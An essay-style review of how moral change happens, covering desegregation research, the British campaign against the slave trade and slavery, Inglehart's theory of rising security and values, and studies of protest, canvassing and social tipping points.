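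Fuerstein builds on John Dewey, an American pragmatist who treated moral judgements as hypotheses to be tested by acting on them. Anderson stresses that such tests expose false predictions, such as the planters' belief that free people would not work. Fuerstein adds that the tests also change people's feelings. A white parent who has met black people only as servants will respond to an argument for equality with the emotions that experience taught him. Segregation thus helps to produce the attitudes that make it seem reasonable, and debate alone tends to favour existing arrangements.

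In Fuerstein's model (*Experiments in living together*, 2024), a dissatisfied minority states its grievance and wins enough allies, among voters or in a court, to change the rules. The new rules bring people together as classmates or colleagues. They come to care about some of what matters to one another and to see themselves as members of the same community, and public approval grows after the law has changed. Fuerstein applies this model to same-sex marriage and to women's entry into the workforce.

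Fuerstein considers the objection that if new arrangements reshape feelings, a country that introduced harsher segregation might come to approve of that too. He replies that in a democracy the people it harmed would recognize the harm, organize and eventually overturn it, while a good change would remove the ignorance on which opposition to it rested. The Southern states tried something like this after Reconstruction, when they built a system of segregation that lasted more than half a century with the support of most white Southerners. Fuerstein can answer that the South was no democracy, since few black people there could vote. That answer preserves his theory, but it means that people can be expected to correct a harmful experiment only if those it harms already have considerable power.

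The evidence on schools is mixed. In surveys, about a third of white Americans in 1942 said that black and white children should attend the same schools, compared with about half in 1956 and more than four-fifths in 1972. Much of this change came before most white Southerners had any experience of integrated schools. In 1964 only about 2 per cent of black children in the South went to school with white children. White support for federal enforcement of desegregation fell in the 1970s, when courts were ordering cities to bus children between neighbourhoods.

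Fuerstein cites research in which children at mixed schools show less racial bias and people with friends in another group are less hostile to it. But tolerant families may choose mixed schools, and tolerant people make such friends more easily. In 1978 the psychologist Walter Stephan reviewed studies of desegregation itself and found that it generally did not reduce white pupils' prejudice, and that black pupils' prejudice against whites rose about as often as it fell. Most of those studies covered only the first year or two, often in schools where parents and teachers were openly hostile.

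Gordon Allport, the psychologist who made the classic case for contact between groups in 1954, would not have expected much from such schools. He thought that contact reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, work towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Elliot Aronson tried to create these conditions in newly desegregated classrooms in Austin, Texas, in 1971. He gave each child in a small mixed group one part of the lesson, so that they had to learn from one another, and the children came to like their groupmates more.

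Longer-term evidence is more favourable to Fuerstein. In 2002 Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped using race to assign pupils to schools and redrew its school boundaries. Stephen Billings and colleagues compared white pupils who had lived on opposite sides of the new boundaries. Those assigned to schools with 10 percentage points more minority pupils were roughly a tenth less likely to register as Republicans as adults. Something about the schools had a lasting effect on political identity, although party registration is a crude measure of how people feel about their neighbours.

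Black families gained from desegregation in ways that had little to do with how white people felt about it. The economist Rucker Johnson compared children who were at school before and after a court ordered their district to desegregate. He found that black children exposed to desegregation stayed in education longer and earned more as adults, while white children did no worse. Black families also bore most of the burden, as school boards closed many black schools and dismissed or demoted thousands of black teachers and principals. The legal scholar Derrick Bell, who had worked on desegregation cases, argued in 1976 that civil rights lawyers kept pursuing racial balance when many black parents mainly wanted better schools.

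### Who interpreted the results

In several of these cases, people agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether it was good. People in the sugar trade saw a Jamaican family growing yams on a hillside as a loss, while the family saw it as a success. A doctor saw an attendant buttoning a student's shirt as a sign of dependence, but the student saw it as a sign of independence. When participants could get their interpretation taken into account, they changed the accepted idea of the good. This supports Anderson's view that participants should help judge experiments in living.

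Giving participants the power to interpret a trial did not make it succeed. The volunteers at New Harmony argued freely about their community, and it still collapsed. Infant schools like the one at New Lanark spread widely, though the villagers there had no say. Kibbutz members had the most control, and they used it to abandon part of the plan. The founders' theory had failed, but the members had found and corrected a mistake within a few decades, without needing permission from anyone who profited from it.

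Results also spread more easily when outsiders could adopt one part at a time. A town could open an infant school, or a state could pay for attendants, without reorganizing everything else. Haitian and Jamaican smallholding had no such part for planters or treasuries to adopt. They lost money because of it, and most of them treated it as a problem to solve.

The Berkeley students persuaded officials partly because they gained some official power themselves. In 1975 the governor of California appointed Ed Roberts to run the rehabilitation agency that had once judged him unfit to work.

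## What did the campaign against slavery do that argument and pity could not?

By the 1780s many people in Britain thought slavery was wrong, but very few did anything about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown regards this as normal. People heard about the slave trade, felt horrified and carried on as before. He compares them with people who know that killing animals for food is cruel and still eat meat, and he told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of it himself. He thinks historians need to explain why anyone acted.

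The good at stake was personal freedom, in the basic sense of not being someone else's property. People had always wanted it for themselves without wanting it for everyone. Brown describes West African princes, some of them prominent slave traders, whose captors shipped them to the Americas. They got home by way of England and went back to selling people. Christians and Muslims had long objected to enslaving members of their own faith, but few people before the eighteenth century thought that nobody anywhere should be a slave.

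### A quarrel over blame

Most Europeans who disliked slavery had thought of it as part of how the world worked. That changed when Britain quarrelled with its American colonies. Colonists who objected to new taxes gained little by claiming British rights, because under the British constitution those rights came with the rule of Parliament. So they appealed to natural rights, which people have whatever Parliament decides. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker who sent antislavery pamphlets throughout the colonies and to England, asked about the natural rights of Africans. British writers mocked the colonists for demanding liberty while they owned slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

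Both sides now treated slavery as something people had chosen and could be blamed for, though neither was proposing to free anyone. If owning slaves showed bad character, people had a reason to oppose slavery in public, because doing so showed good character. The British found this easy because few people in Britain owned slaves, and a judge had ruled in 1772 that a master could not ship a slave out of England by force.

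Brown argues that the Revolution made an antislavery movement possible by dividing an elite that had profited from slavery and kept quiet about it. He doesn't claim that it caused the movement. His best evidence is that ideas alone had not been enough. Roman and medieval lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature, and the idea of natural rights was also old, yet neither had led to a campaign. We can't tell whether some other quarrel would also have made a movement possible.

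### Quaker discipline

Quakers owned and traded slaves as their neighbours did, but they had no clergy who could silence a dissenter. From the 1680s a few members objected that slavery depended on violence, which Quakers rejected, and encouraged luxury and pride. By the mid-1700s many Quakers feared that their religion had become a mere habit, and giving up slaves was a way to renew it. In the 1760s and 1770s they decided to expel members who went on owning slaves.

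At first, the Quakers who opposed slavery wanted to settle what it meant to be a Quaker and had no plan to reform the empire. Where they lived also mattered. In the northern colonies, slaves usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population and did the same work as poor white people, so those colonies could manage without them. Barbados had many Quakers too, but the whole island depended on sugar and slavery, and the dissenters there made little progress.

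The American Quakers then asked their friends in London to lobby Parliament. The Londoners had happily agreed that slavery was wrong, which required little of them, but they did not want to attract attention. They finally sent Parliament a petition in 1783, but it had no result.

### Petitions, a diagram and a life story

On 22 May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They targeted only the trade because they expected slavery to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives. Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican who had come to the subject through a Cambridge essay competition, travelled more than 35,000 miles as their organizer, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. Brown considers him the most important person in the English movement and thinks he joined partly to make a name for himself.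 He doesn't hold this against Clarkson, since he thinks people with a modest view of their own abilities seldom try to lead a movement.

The society asked its supporters to petition Parliament. Manchester's petition had 10,639 signatures, which Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* puts at more than a fifth of the town's population. Petitions in 1788 gathered over 100,000 signatures in total, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. People had long petitioned about local matters such as poor relief, or about laws that affected their trade, but most of the 1788 petitioners had nothing to gain for themselves.

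Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* traces how organizers in Plymouth raised petitions between 1788 and the 1830s. Leading townsmen signed a request to the mayor, the mayor called a public meeting, and the meeting approved a petition. One organizer advised colleagues in the next town to meet privately beforehand and agree on the resolutions and speakers. Most of the organizers whose names survive were well-off professional men, but women also gave money, including a maidservant from a nearby village who contributed a few shillings.

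Plymouth also produced the campaign's best-known image. After Clarkson visited in November 1788, the local committee used evidence from parliamentary hearings to draw the *Brookes*, a Liverpool slave ship, with Africans packed in rows between its decks. A new law limited the ship to 454 captives, but it had carried more than 600 on an earlier voyage. Brown thinks campaigners had to make people look at something they already knew about but preferred not to think about.

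In 1789 Olaudah Equiano published his autobiography, which let British readers get to know one African well. He wrote that kidnappers had taken him as a boy from his home in what is now Nigeria, but a baptismal record gives his birthplace as South Carolina, and historians disagree about which is true. He served in the Royal Navy, earned enough by trading to buy his freedom in 1766, and later toured Britain and Ireland to sell his book, which went through nine editions in his lifetime. He, Ottobah Cugoano and other black Londoners wrote to newspapers and politicians as the Sons of Africa. Cugoano had demanded an end to slavery itself in 1787, more than thirty years before the movement's white leaders did.

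### Giving up sugar

In 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. Later that year William Fox published a pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar and rum. He argued that buyers shared the slave trader's guilt. He calculated that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by abstaining for 21 months.

Clarkson estimated from what he heard in the towns he passed through that 300,000 people gave up sugar, but nobody made a proper count. The slave revolt in Saint-Domingue was also making sugar more expensive, so some families may have given it up partly to save money. Still, the boycott helped with the problem Brown describes, because it gave people who felt that slavery was wrong something to do about it whenever they made tea. That included women, who could not vote but often decided what the household bought.

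In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 400,000 names, roughly one for every 25 people in Great Britain. Scotland sent 185, largely because William Dickson, a former resident of Barbados, had toured the country for three months. The Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords postponed the matter. Britain went to war with revolutionary France the next year, mass petitioning began to look like sedition, and the campaign almost stopped.

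### From the slave trade to slavery

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, without another wave of petitions on that scale. William Pitt, the prime minister, had died the year before. Several members of the new government had long wanted abolition, and it was one of the few things they could agree on. They first stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to the colonies of France and its allies, which they could present as a war measure. In February 1807 the Commons voted for full abolition by 283 to 16. The petitions of 1792 can't have forced this vote fifteen years later, but they had helped make abolition a respectable cause, and its supporters were ready when the government changed.

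The 1807 act freed none of the more than 700,000 people already enslaved in British colonies, and slavery there continued. The campaigners first asked for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, and then for milder treatment. In 1823 the government adopted a policy of "amelioration", including a ban on flogging women, but most colonial assemblies resisted it. Plymouth's organizers also supported amelioration, probably because it would attract the most signatures. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked such caution in *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* (1824). Women's antislavery societies took up her demand, and in 1830 the national society dropped the word "gradual" from its name.

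Enslaved people rebelled in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara (now part of Guyana) in 1823 and in Jamaica at the end of 1831. They followed the debates in London, and many believed that the king had freed them and that their masters were hiding the news. In Jamaica an enslaved Baptist deacon, Samuel Sharpe, planned a strike for wages, to begin after Christmas. It grew into a revolt of as many as 60,000 people. Fourteen white people died, and soldiers and courts killed more than 500 rebels. White mobs then burned Baptist and Methodist chapels, and missionaries returned to Britain to describe what they had seen.

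The Reform Act of 1832 brought in a Parliament more open to the abolitionists. Nearly a million and a quarter people petitioned against colonial slavery, according to a tally in a periodical of the time, transcribed by the digital collection NCSE. At an average of 263 names each, that makes more than 4,500 petitions. In August 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid the slaveholders £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and paid the freed people nothing. It compensated the slaveholders because many members feared that taking their property without payment would put other kinds of property at risk.

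### Why the Golden Rule settled nothing

White abolitionists often appealed to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. They argued that a slaveholder who would hate to be a slave should free his own. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, finds that this argument had little effect in the United States because slaveholders accepted the rule but disputed how it applied. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, replied in 1822 that a father may want his son to obey him, but the Golden Rule doesn't oblige the father to obey the son. Furman thought the rule covered only what we could reasonably want in the other person's position, which for a slave meant a kind master. The rule can't show that he was wrong unless we already agree that nobody should be a slave.

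Anderson thinks better arguments would not have helped much, because people who can enforce their wishes easily mistake what they want for what is right, and this moral bias affected those judging the arguments. It affected even opponents of slavery. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but proposed to free slaves over a period of decades. He imagined that they would take revenge if freed all at once, and that their former masters could teach them to use their freedom. Perhaps he was also making a practical concession to the owners, who had more power to block reform than husbands did. That might explain the delay, but not why he thought slaveholders would make good teachers.

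Pity was weak in a different way, because it could be satisfied without ending slavery. The campaign's emblem, from Josiah Wedgwood's pottery firm, showed a kneeling man in chains who asks, "Am I not a man and a brother?" Someone who only pities him will be satisfied if his owner stops beating him, and proposals to ameliorate slavery promised that much. Pity also wears off. Brown passes homeless people on cold mornings in New York, thinks this is awful and he should perhaps do something, then remembers he is late for work. Black abolitionists asked for legal and political rights, which last longer than sympathy.

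Anderson argues that contention can succeed where argument and pity fail, because the powerful can let people talk forever as long as they can carry on as usual. In her interview for Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she says that white Southerners in the civil rights era were happy to let people talk until boycotts and blocked streets made it impossible to carry on as usual. Resistance also provides evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and no free workers went South to become slaves, which contradicted the claim, repeated throughout slaveholders' books, that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers.

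People who demand respect also show that they can do what their opponents say they can't. A man who organizes a strike across dozens of plantations is plainly able to run his own life. Such resistance took away one of the slaveholders' excuses for denying people freedom, but those too frightened or ill to resist had just as much right to be free.

Not every new good can depend on contention by those who stand to benefit. Horses, for example, gained legal protection from cruelty though they could not campaign for it. Anderson's theory is more plausible for people who can speak for themselves but whom others have refused to hear.

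### Four displays

The sociologist Charles Tilly studied how campaigners show the public that they must be taken seriously. He identified four qualities they display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Respectable clothes or the support of clergymen suggest worthiness. Badges, songs and shared slogans show unity, while crowds and signatures show numbers. Campaigners show commitment by giving something up or facing punishment. In a 1999 essay Tilly suggested multiplying the four. A small group can then make up for its size with great commitment, but a movement that scores zero on any of the four has no strength.

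The British campaign showed worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Its supporters in Plymouth included respectable lawyers and bankers, and thousands of people showed their unity by wearing or displaying Wedgwood's medallion. Petitions showed how many people supported the campaign, and those who gave up sugar in their tea showed at least modest commitment. As Huzzey recounts, Tilly thought the campaign's success made it a model for later movements in Britain and abroad.

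Anderson uses the four displays to explain how movements correct moral bias. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, doubts that the campaign worked this way. She points out that most Britons already knew slavery was wrong, and that the slave trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided the moral question and talked about the trade's economic value. The campaigners were also nearly all white Britons. Slaves had rebelled throughout history, so their resistance can't by itself explain what happened between 1787 and 1807. Tam thinks people supported the trade because they saw it as part of what made Britain great, and that the campaign won by persuading them it disgraced the nation.

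Britons' later conduct supports her argument. Huzzey's earlier essay, *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012), argues that Britons petitioned and gave up sugar because they felt their own country was guilty. Few felt responsible for slavery elsewhere, even when they bought its products. After 1833 British mills went on spinning cotton grown by American slaves, and in 1846 Parliament voted to stop taxing slave-grown foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from British colonies.

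Tam's account fits the campaign against the slave trade better than Anderson's. Anderson's fits emancipation better, because resistance by enslaved people in Jamaica helped to change the debate in London, and because the main question by then was whether enslaved people were ready for freedom. Tam may also overstate how much the public had already understood. Britons had come to accept that black people should be free, but not that they were equals. According to Brown, almost everyone in the movement knew that slavery was cruel and still thought that Africans were inferior.

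### Respect

The German philosopher Axel Honneth would say that this left the rebels' main demand unmet. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he uses "recognition" to mean how people regard and treat one another, rather than a society's acceptance of a good. He argues that people need love from those close to them, equal rights under the law, and esteem for what they contribute, and that without these they find it hard to trust, respect or value themselves. In his view, social struggles begin when people who feel insulted or humiliated discover that others share the experience, so material interests alone do not explain these struggles.

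Slavery denied all three kinds of recognition. An owner could sell a woman's child, the law treated her as property, and white society despised her. Emancipation changed her legal status but did little about the contempt. Sharpe's reported words before his execution also fit Honneth's theory: "I would rather die upon yonder gallows than live in slavery." But his strikers had asked for wages, and after emancipation freed people wanted land. The philosopher Nancy Fraser objects that the theory gives too little weight to such economic demands. Honneth replies that a dispute about pay is also a dispute about whose work deserves respect. That may be true of the Jamaican strike, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any demand could count as a demand for respect.

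Moody-Adams focuses more on what people learn from taking part in a movement. She argues that philosophers should study movements because their members work out new answers to questions about justice. Members of the antislavery campaign did this at least twice. They first opposed the slave trade, then sought a kinder form of slavery, and finally demanded immediate freedom, partly because Heyrick and the women's societies had argued with the leaders. Some women in the campaign then began to ask about their own rights. When a world antislavery convention in London refused to seat women as delegates in 1840, Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton met there and discussed holding a women's rights convention, which they held at Seneca Falls eight years later.

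### Profit and sea power

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that morality had little to do with abolition. He thought profits from slavery had helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that the new industrialists then turned against a system they no longer needed. If he was right, the petitions and boycotts contributed little to abolition.

Most historians no longer accept the simplest form of this argument. The movement began when the slave trade was flourishing, and many economic historians think British slavery could have kept growing through the nineteenth century. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But economic interests help explain who resisted. A petitioner in Manchester lost nothing by signing, and by the 1820s a shrinking share of the British elite had money in slavery.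 Brown thinks the link between abolition and industry needs more research.

British power explains much of the spread of abolition to other countries. After 1815 Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and used diplomacy and warships to make other countries give up the slave trade. Brazil, for example, began to enforce its ban only in 1850, after the British navy entered its harbours to seize slave ships. But Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue won their freedom in 1793 while Britain was invading the colony to restore slavery. Brown therefore goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force.

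Even where abolition depended on the navy, someone had to persuade the British government to send it. In 1814 the government made a peace treaty that let France resume its slave trade, and the number of people who petitioned against this surprised ministers. Huzzey notes that it was a safe cause, which even Caribbean slaveholders could support, since they had already lost their own supply of captives. Sea power can explain how abolition spread to countries with no strong movement of their own, but not why so many people in Britain, voters and non-voters, wanted it to spread.

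### Who asked the enslaved?

Brown now thinks his book on abolition did not sufficiently emphasize that the movement's leaders took no real interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. Nearly all of the leaders expected freed people to keep working on the plantations. That helps explain why Parliament compensated the owners and imposed apprenticeship, and why so many abolitionists were disappointed when Jamaican families left the sugar estates.

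Enslaved and formerly enslaved people did speak to the British public, though, and some campaigners helped them. In 1831 the secretary of the Anti-Slavery Society published the life story of Mary Prince, who had been a slave in Bermuda and Antigua. To those who claimed that slaves were happy and did not want to be free, she answered, "I never heard a slave say so." She told readers directly what she wanted, but she had no vote on the terms of emancipation. A lesson from the Open University places the truly radical opponents of slavery among the people who freed themselves in Haiti, which is fair as a judgement of who demanded most. In Britain's colonies, however, enslaved people could not have changed the law without allies in London, and those allies set most of the terms.

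### Movements on the other side

Slavery's defenders organized too. Planters, merchants and shipowners also sent petitions, as UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* records. When the Commons voted in 1792 to abolish the slave trade gradually, carpenters in Liverpool talked of pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended. One of Liverpool's MPs claimed that ten thousand inhabitants supported the trade, but *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, a history of the campaign, finds no Liverpool petition for it with more than 2,320 names.

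The abolitionists had more support, but that doesn't prove they were right. In 1925 more than 30,000 members of the revived Ku Klux Klan marched through Washington in matching white robes. They had numbers and unity, and many of their white neighbours considered them worthy and committed citizens. The University of Bath acknowledges in its summary of Anderson's lecture that movements can be reactionary as well as progressive.

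Anderson's best reply is that contention corrects moral bias when it comes from people under someone else's power and forces the powerful to answer them. The Klan used threats and violence to stop black Americans from voting or organizing, which protected its members from the people best placed to tell them they were wrong. Jamaica's planters did much the same when they hanged the strikers and burned the missionaries' chapels. The planters failed partly because the surviving missionaries could sail to Britain and tell the story there.

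## Do movements change values, or do rising wealth and safety?

The Britons who petitioned against the slave trade lived in one of the richest countries of their day. Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, argued from 1971 until his death in 2021 that people who grow up in rich, safe societies care more about freedom. If he was right, movements may mostly benefit from a change in values that they did not cause.

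### Growing up secure

Inglehart's theory assumes that people give priority to whatever is scarce and largely keep the priorities they form while growing up. So someone who went hungry as a child will still worry about food prices in old age, while someone who has always taken survival for granted will want other things, which Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, lists as autonomy, self-expression and the quality of life.

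Inglehart first tested the idea with surveys in six West European countries. Interviewers read out four national goals and asked people to choose the two that mattered most: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called people who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". Materialists heavily outnumbered postmaterialists among the old, but the gap narrowed with each younger generation, which Inglehart attributed to rising security. Surveys of the same generations over the next 35 years did not show them becoming more materialist as they aged, which is evidence against age itself as the explanation. In the early 1970s these countries had about four materialists for every postmaterialist, and by the 2000s the numbers were roughly equal.

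Inglehart later directed the World Values Survey, which has covered 97 countries with almost 90 per cent of the world's population (Inglehart and Welzel 2011). In *Freedom Rising*, Welzel (2014) combines answers to twelve of its questions from 106,609 people into an index of "emancipative values". The questions cover independence in children, tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, equality between women and men, and people's say in politics. Richer countries generally score higher. *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, a review of Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book, describes the sequence they propose, in which economic security leads people to value self-expression and then to demand democracy.

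Critics have disputed each step of this argument. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the four goals Inglehart asked people to choose from included fighting inflation but not unemployment. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the 1980s, fewer people chose fighting inflation, so the public looked more postmaterialist even as many people became less secure. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen found in 2017 that self-expression values no longer predicted democracy once they controlled for lasting differences between countries. Welzel's index also did not rise in the countries that looked most likely to become democratic in the 1990s.

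Some values have changed too fast for the theory to explain. In Gallup's polls, 27 per cent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2022. Old people dying and young people growing up can't alone account for so large a change in 26 years, and many people of all ages changed their minds. Inglehart and two colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that norms about sex and gender had moved unusually quickly. They suggested that the wish to conform slows the spread of a new norm until it seems to have majority support, and then speeds it up.

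### Threat

Buchanan and Powell reach a similar view from evolutionary biology. Some water fleas grow armour only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Buchanan and Powell think human morality is similarly adaptable. People who notice signs of danger from outsiders restrict their moral concern to their own group, while people who grow up without such signs can extend it to outsiders. Sauer (2019) explains that Buchanan and Powell wanted to answer the suspicion that minds adapted to the Stone Age are incapable of moral progress.

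Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the label strange but the point probably right. Theories of this kind rest partly on studies showing that people favour their own group more in countries with more infectious disease. Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich reanalysed such data in 2013 and found that weak government predicted favouritism better than disease did. This counts against disease as the cause but still fits the broader idea that insecurity makes people rely on their own group.

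*Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* (2021) argues that moral reasoning can't be a luxury good. The slaves who rebelled in Saint-Domingue did demand freedom in conditions as harsh as any. But they wanted it for themselves, and the threat theory is mainly about when people extend concern to others.

Buchanan and Powell add that gains in inclusion can erode if many people come to believe, even wrongly, that harsh conditions have returned. Campaigners can create that belief, so threat is less independent of movements than wealth is as an explanation. Griffith's film did this by presenting black men as a danger to white women.

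### Protests and votes

Wealth and safety usually change slowly, so they can't easily explain why opinion sometimes jumps within months. In December 1962 about 5 per cent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, 48 per cent did. The figure then fell almost as quickly, which suggests that many people noticed the issue but didn't change their priorities for long.

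Wasow (2020) argues in *Agenda Seeding* that black activists overcame their lack of power by getting into the news. They often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcast. Peaceful protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked it, led newspapers and members of Congress to discuss rights. When protesters used violence, the discussion shifted to riots and order.

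Wasow also compared county votes in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest of some size had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while exposure to violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

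Protests don't happen at random, so Wasow used the weather as a further test. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, and rain made them less likely. Rain that week presumably affected the November election only by keeping people indoors in April. Using this method, Wasow estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points, enough to tip the election to Richard Nixon. Rain earlier in the month, before the assassination, made no difference. However, a storm covers many counties at once, so one week of weather provides few independent comparisons. Wasow's simpler models also gave a smaller loss, of less than two points.

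Nonviolent protest didn't always win votes. The Poor People's Campaign, which King had planned and his colleagues carried out in 1968, had no detectable average effect on the congressional elections of 1968 and 1970. In the South, Democrats did worse near its protests.

### Do the effects last?

Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, used surveys from 2006 to 2011 to compare white people in counties that had civil rights protests between 1960 and 1965 with white people in counties that did not. White people in the protest counties expressed less racial resentment and were more likely to be Democrats. Their support for affirmative action was 2 percentage points higher.

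Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, found that Mazumder had left out college education. Students and graduates were much more likely to protest, and white graduates hold more liberal views on race. When Biggs and colleagues controlled for the number of students and graduates in 1960, along with other local conditions, the 2-point effect fell to about 1 point. Eight of the nine combinations of attitudes and protest measures they tested showed no statistically significant effect. Mazumder had also relied on the *New York Times* to identify where protests took place, but the newspaper had reported no civil rights protest in 20 of 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960.

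Biggs and colleagues still think the movement changed white opinion, but mostly outside the places where people marched. Organizers at Birmingham and Selma expected local officials to respond with violence, and wanted viewers hundreds of miles away to see it and demand federal action. If people in every county watch the same broadcast, a comparison between counties will miss most of the effect.

Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, followed the whole country day by day through 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to climate change. Tweets and internet searches about an issue rose sharply when protests began and returned to normal within two weeks. Opinions and voting intentions hardly moved, even after the Women's March of January 2017, which drew more than four million people.

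The exception was the wave of protests after a Minneapolis policeman killed George Floyd in 2020. Americans' views on racial discrimination became more liberal and remained so for some time, though Floyd's death and the press coverage may have had this effect without the marches. In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), Gethin and Pons report that legislators also became more active on racial issues. They suggest that protests that break rules have more effect than orderly demonstrations, and find that protests generally provoke a backlash only if they turn violent. Their results are a reason not to judge a movement by the size of its crowds, but they are weaker evidence about campaigns that last for decades, like the one against slavery.

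### Ten minutes at the door

Canvassers speak to one voter at a time, so researchers can test their work with a proper experiment. In December 2014 Miami-Dade County in Florida banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. Their canvassers visited voters unannounced, asked for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people's experience was similar.

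Broockman and Kalla (2016) randomly assigned 1,825 registered voters to this conversation or to one about recycling. The 501 who came to the door later received online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. Voters who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale than the recycling group did, and were still more accepting three months later. Americans' feelings about gay men and lesbians had warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Once the survey defined "transgender", the voters who had talked about transgender people also supported the new law more strongly than the recycling group, even after watching an advertisement against such laws.

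The result mattered partly because *Science* had just retracted a study of similar canvassing on same-sex marriage, after Broockman and Kalla found irregularities in its data. Later experiments have mostly supported their method but found smaller effects. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more, with 6,869 voters. Conversations in which people exchanged personal stories reduced hostility to unauthorized immigrants for at least four months. In the first experiment the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, so a treated voter would be more accepting than an untreated one about 52 times in 100. Arguments without stories had no effect.

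In video calls with 1,485 people, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, found that a story about an undocumented immigrant reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. The story worked just as well when the canvasser listened poorly, although canvassers had assumed that listening without judgement made people more open to persuasion. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* pools eight experiments with 6,139 people and finds that it makes no meaningful difference whether the canvasser and voter share an age, gender or race. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, found that a conversation with an AI model also reduced prejudice when they measured attitudes straight afterwards.

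How long a change of opinion lasts depends on the subject. In *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes?* (2025), conversations about jailing fewer people had changed voters' opinions a week later, but the change did not hold up well after six months or after voters heard the other side.

Studies of longer contact have given less consistent results. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini found that white support for civil rights grew in places where black Southerners settled during the Great Migration. Contact may not have been the reason, since local newspapers also began to report more Southern lynchings. *The Impact of School Desegregation on Attitudes and Politics* (2020) finds that integrated schools made white pupils more conservative as adults and less favourable to black people, the opposite of what the evidence from Charlotte suggests. In northern Iraq, the political scientist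 Salma Mousa randomly added Muslim players to some Christian football teams. The Christians became more willing to train with Muslims, but their behaviour off the pitch hardly changed.

### What people think others think

Someone can change their mind and go on behaving as before. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's explanation, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), is that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. They may privately dislike the norm, but if everyone hides this, everyone will overestimate support for it.

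An experiment in Saudi Arabia by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Nearly nine in ten said yes, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told half of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. A few months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied for a job. Listening to *New Dawn* in a group may have worked the same way in Rwanda.

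A committed minority can also change what people expect. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different one.

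Minorities of up to 21 per cent failed, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 per cent or more succeeded every time and won over at least 72 per cent of the others. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

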